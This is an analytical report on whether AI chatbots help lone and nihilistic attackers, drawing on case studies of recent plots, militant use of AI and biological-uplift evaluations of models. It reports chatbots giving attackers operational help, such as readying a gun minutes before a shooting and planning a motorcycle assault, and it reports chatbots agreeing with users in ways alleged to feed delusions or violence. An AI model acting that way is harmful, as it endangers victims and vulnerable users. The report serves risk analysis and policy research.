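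The leader of Maniac Murder Cult wanted to carry out a poison attack but had very little ability to do so. In November 2023 Michail Chkhikvishvili, a young Georgian who called himself "Commander Butcher", began planning for an accomplice dressed as Santa Claus to hand out poisoned sweets to people from racial minorities in New York on New Year's Eve. By January he had shifted his focus to Jewish schools and children in Brooklyn. He sent manuals on poisons, including ricin, to his recruit, who was an undercover FBI employee. A judge in Brooklyn sentenced him in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes*.

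American officials have described his motive as both nihilistic and racist. When he pleaded guilty, Attorney General Pamela Bondi spoke of "violent, nihilistic, racist groups," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes*. The same announcement calls Maniac Murder Cult racially motivated, and prosecutors said the group wanted to start a racial and religious war. His lawyer described him as a mentally troubled teenager who "fell under the spell" of extremist material on social media, according to the Associated Press' *Neo-Nazi leader gets 15 years for recruiting violent attacks*.

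The racial account fits him best, since he chose victims by race and religion and boasted of having "murdered for the white race". It may not fit all his followers. The group makes applicants film themselves committing a crime, awards members points for violence, and lists making biological weapons or poisons among the acts that qualify, so a person could pursue the points with little interest in the race war. But the group's members have mostly beaten people, stabbed them or set fires. The U.S. Department of Justice blames Chkhikvishvili for inciting the Antioch school shooting and the stabbing of five people outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey.

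Of the four, the Southport attacker is the closest match to a nihilist. NPR (2026) reported that after he murdered three girls at the dance class, police found ricin under his bed, along with a downloaded document described as an al-Qaida training manual. The Southport Inquiry (2026), the official investigation into the attack, calls the ricin "a crude preparation". The police still decided that his crimes were not terrorism, because they could find no political or religious cause. His fixation on school shootings and mass-casualty attacks had already worried the authorities, according to CBS News' *U.K. knife attack that killed 3 girls in Taylor Swift-themed dance class*. That fixation may also have attracted him to the manual.

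A teenager with no scientific career and no apparent cause took practical steps towards a toxin weapon, but left it at home and took a knife instead. It isn't clear why. He may have doubted that the toxin would work, or wanted to kill in person. START's main database would probably exclude him because he lacked an ideology, and there could be others like him whom nobody has counted.

The motives in other possible cases are less clear. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes the 2014 arrest of Ryan Chamberlain, a Californian whom the FBI accused of trying to isolate the toxin abrin. His motive remains unclear, though some people suggested that he thought the biblical end times were near. Prosecutors said that agents had recovered between 1,000 and 2,000 lethal doses from his flat, but the judge later found that the prosecutors "never had any reliable basis" for saying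 so. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, shared what he said were instructions for chemical weapons. He told the FBI that he wanted to cause "chaos", which sounds nihilistic, but he also claimed to belong to an accelerationist network with neo-Nazi ideas.

### Who would want everyone dead?

Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential terrorism" for violence by people outside government that might wipe out humanity or bring down global civilisation. They think a handful of people almost certainly want this, simply because there are eight billion of us. Someone might be so depressed or traumatised that he comes to hate everyone and wants "a macroscopic version of murder-suicide", which would make him a nihilistic attacker on the largest possible scale. Another might have delusions of being ordered to end the world, and a third might decide to end it because of a private system of beliefs.

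Kallenborn and Ackerman take comfort from the fact that destroying humanity would be far harder for one person than for a group. A group needs a reason that all its members accept, and the two researchers doubt that family loyalty, romance or thrill-seeking would ever be enough. Its members would need an ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of humanity.

They identify three that might. Apocalyptic believers, such as Aum's members, want to destroy a corrupt world to make room for a better one. Some extreme environmentalists think other species can flourish only if humans disappear. One such group, RISE, planned to kill almost everybody and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that only minimising suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to recommend a "benevolent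 world-exploder", who would end all suffering by ending all life. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no attacker who had explicitly adopted it. The man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic in 2025 came close, since he believed he was preventing future suffering, but he attacked one building with an ordinary bomb.

Nihilism is not one of these, yet some nihilists do form groups, though this argument implies they should struggle to. The 764 network and Maniac Murder Cult both hold together largely because members want status among one another, and many members have no serious shared doctrine. But people in these networks regularly expose one another's identities and quarrel over who owns which channel, so it is hard to imagine them working together in secret for years on something difficult.

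Kallenborn and Ackerman write that an engineered disease is the only existing weapon that terrorists could conceivably make themselves and that might threaten everyone, because it reproduces. It would have to overcome the natural limits on how infections spread and kill, as well as the efforts of doctors and governments to stop it. Experts disagree about how far biotechnology could ever remove the natural limits. Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, so they would have to provoke a war between nuclear states, and they couldn't rely on those states' leaders to react as they hoped.

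Sabotage takes much less skill. Someone could disrupt a mission to deflect an asteroid, for example, but this would destroy humanity only if a large enough asteroid were already on its way and there were no time for another attempt. An attack with limited aims could also do unlimited damage by accident. If governments reacted to a biological attack by banning a whole field of research, they might lack the knowledge to deal with a later natural pandemic.

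For all these reasons, Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism to be extremely low, at least in the near to medium term. That judgement is sound, but it covers only existential harm. An epidemic that killed a hundred thousand people would not qualify, and Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that biological weapons could cause mass deaths. Their argument also depends on a loner needing people with other skills. They warn that AI may lower the barriers considerably, and it could do so partly by providing the skills that a loner would otherwise need from colleagues.

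### Why attackers choose guns and knives

The man who killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012 considered bombs and biological weapons but rejected both. His notebook, which prosecutors used at his trial, lists methods of killing and his objections to them. He thought bombs were too tightly regulated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colorado theater shooter James Holmes' notebook* (2015). TheJournal.ie quotes his entry on biological warfare: "Too impatient, requires extensive knowledge, chemicals and equipment." He rejected serial murder as "too personal", with "few kills". He ticked a mass shooting, which he expected to cause "maximum casualties" and to be "easily performed", Westword reported.

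He also ruled out an airport, partly because people would take the attack for terrorism. "The message is there is no message," he wrote, and he referred elsewhere to his "longstanding hatred of mankind". Psychiatrists at the trial agreed that he was mentally ill but not on whether he was legally sane, so he is not a pure example of a nihilistic attacker. Still, even as a former doctoral student in neuroscience, he thought a biological weapon was beyond him. Of the obstacles he listed, AI could help with the knowledge, but it would not give him the chemicals and equipment or make him patient.

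Binder suspects, but cannot show, that many people who carry out conventional attacks first looked into CBRN weapons and gave up, as the Aurora attacker did. START knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder therefore concludes that a government might sometimes do better to leave a plotter struggling with a weapon he will probably never complete than to frighten him into using a gun instead.

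Guns have several advantages over a biological weapon, and how much each one matters depends on what the attacker wants. If he wants fame, a shooting happens at a moment he chooses, in front of witnesses or a camera, and there is little doubt who did it. The victims of a biological attack fall ill later, perhaps in different places, and doctors may at first mistake it for a natural outbreak. The FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. A fame-seeker would have to claim the attack himself and hope people believed him. He would also depart from the tradition he wants to join, since members of the True Crime Community copy the clothes and gestures of earlier killers, most of whom used guns.

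This is a real obstacle, but not a decisive one. The anthrax letters killed five people and frightened the country, drawing far more attention than most shootings with five deaths. Porfiri's team found that surprise brings mass shooters extra fame. An attacker who understood this might want to be the first of his kind, and a manifesto or recorded confession would ensure that he got the credit.

Someone who sincerely wanted everyone dead, and who thought it through, would choose a weapon that spreads over a gun, even if it had only a small chance of working, because no gunman can kill everybody. For most attackers, the greatest advantage of guns is their reliability. The man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group, yet he caused almost ten times as many deaths as the anthrax letters did. That reliability would matter little to someone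 who wanted to kill everyone. He also wouldn't mind if the deaths came slowly, and he would have no use for credit, because nobody would be left to give it.

Very few attackers who express hatred of humanity seem to reason from it to seeking weapons that could kill on a much larger scale. The Madison attacker called humanity "filth" but attacked one school. The Aurora attacker hated mankind and wanted as many deaths as possible, but limited himself to what he believed he could do. Hatred of humanity in a manifesto is therefore weak evidence that the writer would seek a weapon of mass destruction.

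The danger of handling the weapon may not deter either type of attacker, but it can still stop him. If he dies alone at home from his own mistake, he achieves neither the fame that one type seeks nor the death of everyone else that the other hopes for.

Some attackers may also find it more satisfying to kill at close range. People in 764 trade footage of suffering, and someone who wants to watch his victims has little reason to poison them from a distance. But the Aurora attacker's dislike of anything "too personal" suggests that not all attackers feel this way. A shortage of guns doesn't seem to push people towards chemical or biological weapons. The Southport attacker had a toxin but killed with a knife, and the Fagersta attacker used a sword.

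Fame-seekers thus prefer guns partly for the recognition, and that reason would remain even if biological weapons became easy to make. People who want everyone dead have almost no reason to prefer guns except that biological weapons are hard to make. If AI made them easier to make, it would change this second group's choices most, but such people appear to be by far the rarer group.

### The fears after 2001

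Governments have badly overestimated this kind of threat before. The anthrax letters, which arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, convinced senior members of the Bush administration that terrorists had begun using weapons of mass destruction. The CIA then learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who had shown him a sketch of a bomb. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaida had chemical and nuclear weapons, though it almost certainly had no nuclear material usable in a bomb. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

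In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaida. Some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members died in the years of war that followed, far more people than terrorists have ever killed with such weapons.

The actual attacks were crude. Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer in charge of hunting the bombers said the explosions killed the victims, not the gas. Its successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only low-grade mustard gas. Jihadists also tried to make ricin in Britain, Germany and India, but the police arrested them before they used any.

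The argument for taking the danger more seriously now is that lack of skill was always the main obstacle, and AI and synthetic biology may be removing it. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University announced that they had used an AI program to design and make 16 new viruses. The viruses were harmless to people and might one day be used to kill dangerous bacteria, but nobody could have made them this way a few years earlier. In June, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had warned that some AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Unlike the politicians who gave most of the warnings after 2001, they build the technology they are warning about.

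The last point is weaker than it looks. AI companies benefit when people believe their products are powerful, but a warning that a product could help someone commit mass murder also invites regulation and lawsuits. A better reason to take the new warnings seriously is that independent researchers can test what an AI system can do, whereas the claims about Iraq rested on defectors and secret intelligence. So far, however, both examples fall short of the danger in question, because the Stanford team were experts with a laboratory, and answering questions about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out.

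The record since 2001 also mostly concerns organised groups with political or religious aims. They failed with these weapons despite having money, recruits and territory, so it would be surprising if a lone teenager did better unaided. But al-Qaida and Islamic State, at the height of their power, had no AI system to help them, so we can't infer from their failures how far a teenager would get with one.

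## What has AI done for attackers of this kind so far?

People planning attacks have begun asking chatbots for help, mostly with bombs, guns and knives. No publicly known attacker has completed a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with AI's help. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come, and makes nine predictions about how it may occur. The known cases are mainly useful for learning who turns to a chatbot, what they ask, and whether the answers make any difference.

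### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, analyse twelve violent plots in Europe and North America that involved chatbots. The paper covers operational use, meaning help with the attack itself, and excludes cases where extremists used AI only to make or spread propaganda, which many do. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in these regions since the beginning of 2025, or about one every two months.

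Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI to plan it but have released few details. Such details are often scarce because conversations with a chatbot are private, and outsiders usually learn about them only if investigators search a device and someone publishes the results. The true number of plots involving AI is therefore probably higher than the number publicly known.

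ICCT searched for plots that involved a chatbot, so its collection can't show whether chatbots make attacks more frequent or more deadly without a comparison to similar plots in which nobody used one. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, predicted that AI would appear in more terrorism investigations simply because so many people now use chatbots instead of search engines. If 60% of teenagers use chatbots, about 60% of teenage attackers probably will too, even if chatbots have no effect on violence.

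The collection may also miss some nihilistic attackers, because Renard and his colleagues study terrorist and extremist plots. A teenager's plan to kill his classmates may not count as either if it serves no cause.

### Four attackers and what they asked

Four attacks in the first half of 2025 are among the best documented.

| Attack | What the attacker asked about | People killed, apart from the attacker | Nihilistic motive? |
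|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January | Explosives, avoiding surveillance | 0 | No |
| Florida State University, April | His gun, busy times on campus, what happens to school shooters | 2 | Unclear |
| Palm Springs, May | Explosives | 0 | Disputed, probably not |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May | Stabbing, hiding evidence, earlier mass killings | 0 | Partly |

The Las Vegas attacker was a US Army Special Forces soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel and died there. According to the magazine Mother Jones, he had asked ChatGPT for feedback on using explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online, along with warnings against illegal activity. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* calls this the first known criminal use of ChatGPT of such magnitude on US soil. But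 his military training makes the case a poor guide to what AI can do for a novice. The notes that police released describe the explosion as a wake-up call for the country, so he wasn't a nihilist either.

The man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic believed that it is wrong to bring children into the world. According to *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), he used a chatbot to research explosives and how to detonate them. He also seems to have had human help. Federal prosecutors charged a second man, who shared his beliefs, with sending him chemicals for the bomb. A chatbot can't supply chemicals, so that help may well have mattered more. The bomber was probably not a nihilist, since he had a cause.

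The Florida State case comes closest to showing an attacker using AI during an attack. The Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained the alleged shooter's ChatGPT conversations from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had asked when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court. Three minutes before he started firing, he asked how to make a gun ready to shoot. The chatbot told him and offered to adjust its answer if he had a different model of gun. He then killed two people and injured six.

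He could have found the same instructions in a manual or a video, or practised beforehand, as most people who plan a shooting presumably do. Still, the chatbot may have saved him from a delay when one would have mattered most. The conversations included suicidal thoughts, which are common among mass shooters of every kind, but they don't establish why he wanted to kill.

The Finnish 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala used ChatGPT the most persistently. Court documents describe hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing, concealing evidence and mass killings. Mother Jones, relying on CNN's account of those documents, reports nearly four months of use, while Varga reports six. Returning to the subject for that long is some evidence against the idea that attackers like him are too impulsive to prepare. All three girls survived. Stabbing takes little knowledge,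 and months of advice did not produce an unusually deadly or sophisticated attack.

His motive is harder to classify than it first appeared. The ISD analysts saw no political motive, but in the manifesto he emailed to a newspaper, he wrote that he was deliberately targeting girls. Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, regards this as a clear sign of misogyny. Both readings can be right, because a boy who wants to feel significant may choose victims he already despises.

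The boy also used AI to draft the manifesto, according to Wells. Manifestos were already unreliable evidence of motive because attackers copy one another, and now a phrase about emptiness or hatred may come from a chatbot. Investigators would need to read his prompts as well as the finished text to know which ideas were his.

The public evidence doesn't establish that the attacker in any of these four cases would have failed, given up or hurt fewer people without AI, though it doesn't rule this out in the Florida State case. None of the four is a clear case of a nihilistic attacker either. The 18-year-old who attacked Tumbler Ridge had also used ChatGPT and may be a better match, but the police have not released her ChatGPT conversations.

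### What nihilistic networks make with AI

Most extremists who use AI never plan an attack. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compare jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including incels) and nihilistic networks. They find that all four use AI to make and edit images and videos, but for different purposes.

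In their AI images, jihadists mostly avoid human faces, which their form of Islam forbids them to depict, and gore, which could alert the platforms' moderators. They prefer lions, horses and masked fighters, and often add religious chants so that followers understand the message. They have also used interior design programs to create pictures of luxurious rooms with propaganda playing on a television in the background.

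The extreme right has no such rules and puts much more effort into jokes. Some of its images mix Christian and Nazi symbols or deny the Holocaust. Others show famous killers in harmless scenes, usually with the number of people they murdered printed on top. One shows the Christchurch mosque attacker riding a child's pink bicycle. Some of these pictures received thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. They make the murders seem trivial, and moderators have trouble spotting them because the scenes themselves are not violent.

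VOX-Pol reports that crude AI memes are also widespread in violent nihilistic communities. Jihadist images promote a doctrine and extreme-right images usually promote a prejudice, but these communities have no shared doctrine, so their memes probably celebrate the violence itself and the people who committed it. That would fit the True Crime Community and the Teotihuacán attacker's reported AI picture of himself with the Columbine killers. He didn't need AI to plan a shooting, but it let him see himself as part of the group before he attacked anyone.

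If so, the most characteristic use of AI among nihilistic attackers has little to do with weapons. In the second part of the same series, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) warn that content moderators and safety tests tend to look for obvious names and slogans, attack planning or direct incitement. A joke about a dead school shooter can easily contain none of these. According to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026), their full report concludes that one-size-fits-all tests of a model's capabilities will be inadequate, and that specialists should help test how each type of actor uses particular tools.

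They are right about images, but the argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge. A correct answer about a pathogen is equally dangerous whether a jihadist or a bored teenager asks for it, and a developer usually can't tell which one is asking. Knowing the type of attacker helps more in estimating how likely he is to ask and what else might stop him.

### A militant group and a boy in his bedroom

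The best evidence that AI has helped people fight comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports on interviews, held in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, in which former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. According to *The handler was the app* (Ingram), the study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province. The militants described using AI to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, according to a summary by ICCT. Some jihadist groups also give their regional branches training and guidelines on using AI.

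Commanders from the Islamic State faction wanted their fighters to jump motorcycles over the trenches around a military base, as they had seen in a film, and an AI system gave them steps to follow. Mechanics tuned the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram reports that they then captured the base.

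The chatbot's advice was only part of why this worked. The faction also had mechanics, spare motorcycles, land to practise on and enough men to continue after eighteen of them had died, so it could test the advice by trial and error. A lone attacker usually gets one attempt, and an injury in practice may prevent him from making it. Organisations can therefore get more out of imperfect advice than individuals can, even from the same chatbot.

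Loners have more to gain than militant groups from a chatbot's explanations. Groups already have experienced members to teach new ones, so a chatbot partly duplicates what they have. A teenager planning an attack in secret usually has nobody to ask, and asking someone would risk being reported to the police. A chatbot can explain things as a colleague would, but it can't do a colleague's share of the work.

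The former fighters interviewed may misremember or exaggerate, and none of them could say how the group would have fared without AI. But they gave an inside account of its AI use that no collection of court documents can match. The Decoder quotes Juelich as saying that some former members recalled the group considering mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI "remains conventional". The group apparently has not produced such a weapon, despite having money, an interest in doing so and years of practice with AI. However, it already knows how to use AI tools if they become good enough to help.

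Organised use has also been reported outside Nigeria. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes findings by the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism that a group aligned with al-Qaida used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. But terrorists have been building bombs without AI for well over a century, so these findings don't show that the group needed ChatGPT.

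### Saving time or adding ability?

Sceptics accept that attackers use AI but doubt that it has made them much more capable. Wells wrote in September 2025 that none of the publicly known cases involved a capability or technique that would have been hard to get by other means. He also found that terrorists had adopted AI more slowly than organised criminals, who were already using it for fraud, fake identity documents and child abuse images. Subrahmanian took a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), arguing that AI will not transform terrorism overnight but will lower the barriers to planning and propaganda.

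Part of the sceptical case rests on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object or place allows someone to do. A van is built to carry things, but it also affords a terrorist a way to kill pedestrians. Sceptics argue that we should judge whether a technology will change terrorism by what it affords the people who might misuse it, compared with what they already have. A chatbot clearly affords faster research. To say that it affords a new kind of weapon is a much larger claim, because the attacker would still need materials and practical skill. Affordances can also be false, as when a chatbot gives a confident but wrong answer that seems helpful and isn't.

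History gives this argument some support. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has proposed that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and available in shops. Broekaert and Clarke apply her theory to the New Orleans attacker, who used smart glasses for reconnaissance but relied mainly on his truck to kill. Chatbots fit Cronin's description very well and biological weapons fit it badly, so her theory predicts that many attackers will use AI but very few will use it for anything exotic, which matches the cases so far.

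Former Boko Haram members have since said that they began using AI years ago. If they are right, at least one group adopted it faster than it appeared in 2025, and researchers didn't notice because nobody had asked the people involved. That should make sceptics less confident that a lack of public cases means AI isn't being used.

The claim about capability has held up better, since nobody has yet documented an attack by a method that would have been impossible without AI. The attacks in New Delhi and at Florida State involved familiar weapons. More powerful explosives would be a gain for Boko Haram, but the group was setting off deadly bombs long before chatbots existed.

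Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different baselines. Sceptics compare a chatbot's help with what a determined person could have found elsewhere, while people who work with potential attackers are more likely to compare it with what the particular person would have managed alone. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that troubled people can now put together in minutes a plan they would otherwise have been incapable of making. Suppose a teenager would need five weeks of reading to prepare an attack and usually loses interest after two. A chatbot that cuts the reading to five days may let him finish before he loses interest, even though it gives him no new information.

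Faster research could therefore matter a great deal for impatient people, and the sceptics' distinction between efficiency and capability holds only partly for them. It would matter most where finding information is the main obstacle. That probably wasn't so in the four cases above, where guns, knives and a target were all within the attackers' reach. Other people in their position had refrained from attacking mostly because they didn't want to.

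The sceptics' evidence also goes out of date quickly. The attackers of early 2025 used chatbots far weaker than today's, so their experience is a poor guide to what an attacker could learn in 2027. But a better model changes the outcome only if an attacker asks it for help with something difficult, and hardly any known lone attackers have done so.

### Can a chatbot feed the wish to kill?

A chatbot could also affect whether someone wants to attack in the first place. Varga distinguishes AI as an instrument, which serves a plan the user already has, from AI as an environment, which helps to form the plan. He proposes five ways in which ordinary chatbots might do the second:

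- They tend to agree with users, because companies train them partly on people's ratings and people like agreement.
- Users grow attached to them and may come to trust them more than friends or relatives.
- Each conversation starts where the last one stopped, so extreme ideas gradually come to seem normal.
- Nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody objects.
- The chatbot reflects the user's own words back, so the user takes the resulting beliefs for his own.

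Researchers have documented the first two independently of violence. The others plausibly extend older ideas about persuasion and radicalisation. Varga accepts that the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He also has a stake in the question because he developed a product that monitors conversations between people and AI for signs of radicalisation.

In the best-known case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow that he meant to use on Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about five thousand messages with a companion chatbot he called Sarai. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism laws for the British government, wrote that he knew of no other case in which a chatbot had apparently discussed attack-planning with a user. GNET points out that this has since changed, because attackers in several countries discussed their plans with chatbots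 in 2025. But discussing a plan with a chatbot is different from getting one from it, and in most of these cases the user seems to have treated the chatbot as a source of information.

*You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes another of Hall's warnings, about a "terrorist chatbot" that extremists would build specifically to draw people into their beliefs. Nihilistic networks have less reason to build one, since they have no doctrine to teach. The more relevant risk in their case is an ordinary chatbot that agrees with a lonely teenager's complaints about other people.

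Threat assessors judge how dangerous a particular person is. One with psychiatric expertise described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people got technical information from a chatbot and felt powerful as a result, a feeling he called "intoxicating and reinforcing". If he is right, asking for instructions can strengthen the wish to use them, which blurs the line between AI as an attacker's instrument and AI as part of the attacker's environment. Most of these cases involved possible violence at work, so the people may have had ordinary grievances rather than nihilistic motives.

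Lawsuits make more dramatic claims. One alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. Another alleges that Google's Gemini sent an armed man in Florida on imaginary missions, one of which nearly ended in mass murder near Miami's airport, and later encouraged his suicide. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. Both men appear to have been delusional, which makes them more like psychotic attackers than nihilistic ones. Lawyers for grieving families will also naturally choose the worst passages from very long conversations.

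The strongest reason to doubt that chatbots make people violent is that the violent thoughts may come first. Someone who is already thinking about murder has good reason to talk to a chatbot about it, since it's always available and won't tell his parents. His messages would then become more violent over time even if the chatbot had no influence on him. Friends, rivals and online communities also usually play a part in how people become violent, and most young attackers had plenty of contact with these. The practitioners whom Mother Jones interviewed disagree about how much the technology matters, and one stressed that a shooter's motives usually have several sources.

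ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by early 2026, and only a few are known to have attacked anyone. That doesn't rule out an important effect on the number of attacks. If the chatbot turned one user in 100 million into an attacker, that would mean about eight attacks, enough to account for most of the well-known cases but too few for any survey to detect.

Researchers have begun to test the chatbots themselves. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against online extremism. The foundation tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of conversation. In one, a user looks for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot should recognise when to decline or leave something out. In the other, the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid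 making it more extreme. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the human judges think it failed, rather than requiring them all to agree, because people disagree about where harm begins.

ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends testing longer conversations that escalate, which is sensible if the danger builds up over weeks. Both approaches measure what a chatbot writes but can't measure its effect on the person reading it, and it would be unethical to test that effect by exposing angry teenagers to a chatbot that encourages them.

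The theory also fits some nihilistic attackers better than others. Those who kill for recognition want people to admire them publicly and remember them after they die. The True Crime Community offers both, while a chatbot can praise their plans but offers neither. A chatbot might matter more to someone who has no such community, or who mainly wants to die and to hear that his contempt for other people is justified. It could also talk such a person out of an attack, but nobody would hear about it because no attack would happen.

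AI companies could learn more about whether a chatbot's agreement encourages violence without experimenting on vulnerable people, because they already change how agreeable their models are from one version to the next. When a new version is less agreeable, a company could take users who had mentioned violence before the change and check whether their later conversations became less violent than those of similar users still on the old version. If the two groups' conversations remained similar, the chatbot's agreement was probably not causing the violent talk.

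## How much does AI help an untrained person towards such a weapon?

The known attackers who used chatbots mostly asked about guns, knives and bombs, so their cases can't show how much AI would help someone who wanted a biological weapon. Researchers have to estimate that by testing what AI models know, having experts grade plans that people write with a model's help, and observing what beginners can do in a laboratory. These methods give very different impressions. AI models now score far above specialists on written questions about virology, but in a large laboratory trial in 2025, beginners with AI finished the work no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

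### What a model knows

SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risks, uses the Virology Capabilities Test to compare models with virologists. The questions cover laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores from 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on a related test about human pathogens, on which experts scored 31%.

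The experts' low scores partly reflect strict marking, because a test-taker earns credit only by choosing every correct statement in a question and no incorrect ones. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who is right 91% of the time will do so about 62% of the time. The models are still better than the experts, but a threefold gap in scores can come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on each statement.

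A high score also doesn't show what an ordinary user could get from the model. SecureBio measured the 61% on a version with its biological filters switched off, and excluded any question the model refused to answer. Specialists write the questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

Researchers can reduce this problem by having beginners answer the questions with a model's help, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Ten participants in that study came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and another 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. This design tests whether a layperson can extract a model's knowledge, but all the work takes place on a computer.

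### Grading plans on paper

In a planning exercise, people use a model to plan a difficult project and experts judge the result. This is closer to real use than an exam, because participants must decide themselves what they need to find out. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, along with tests of knowledge and computer work. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave substantial help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

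Amodei later wrote that by mid-2025, the company's measurements suggested models might be "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This cautious statement is about parts of the process, but people can easily mistake it for a claim about completed weapons. It also gives no starting likelihood, and tripling a tiny chance still leaves failure almost certain. If success means a better plan, its author may still be unable to carry it out.

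In a newer exercise, participants used Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved organisations in fields such as biomedical research (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They worked on one of two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the results from the system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

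Those figures suggest a large time saving, but they come from graders' estimates and users' opinions. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating a small change to existing work as a major novelty. The highest-rated report came from a team of experts, who can spot such mistakes more easily than beginners. Anthropic uses the exercise to test whether AI helps specialists, so the result is little evidence of what an untrained person could do. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

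### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

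The five tasks used a harmless virus to simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. The people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned the study expecting 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to finish, while the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 27% and 12%.

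Hong and colleagues calculate that, because of the low numbers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold, so it is poor evidence that AI was useless.

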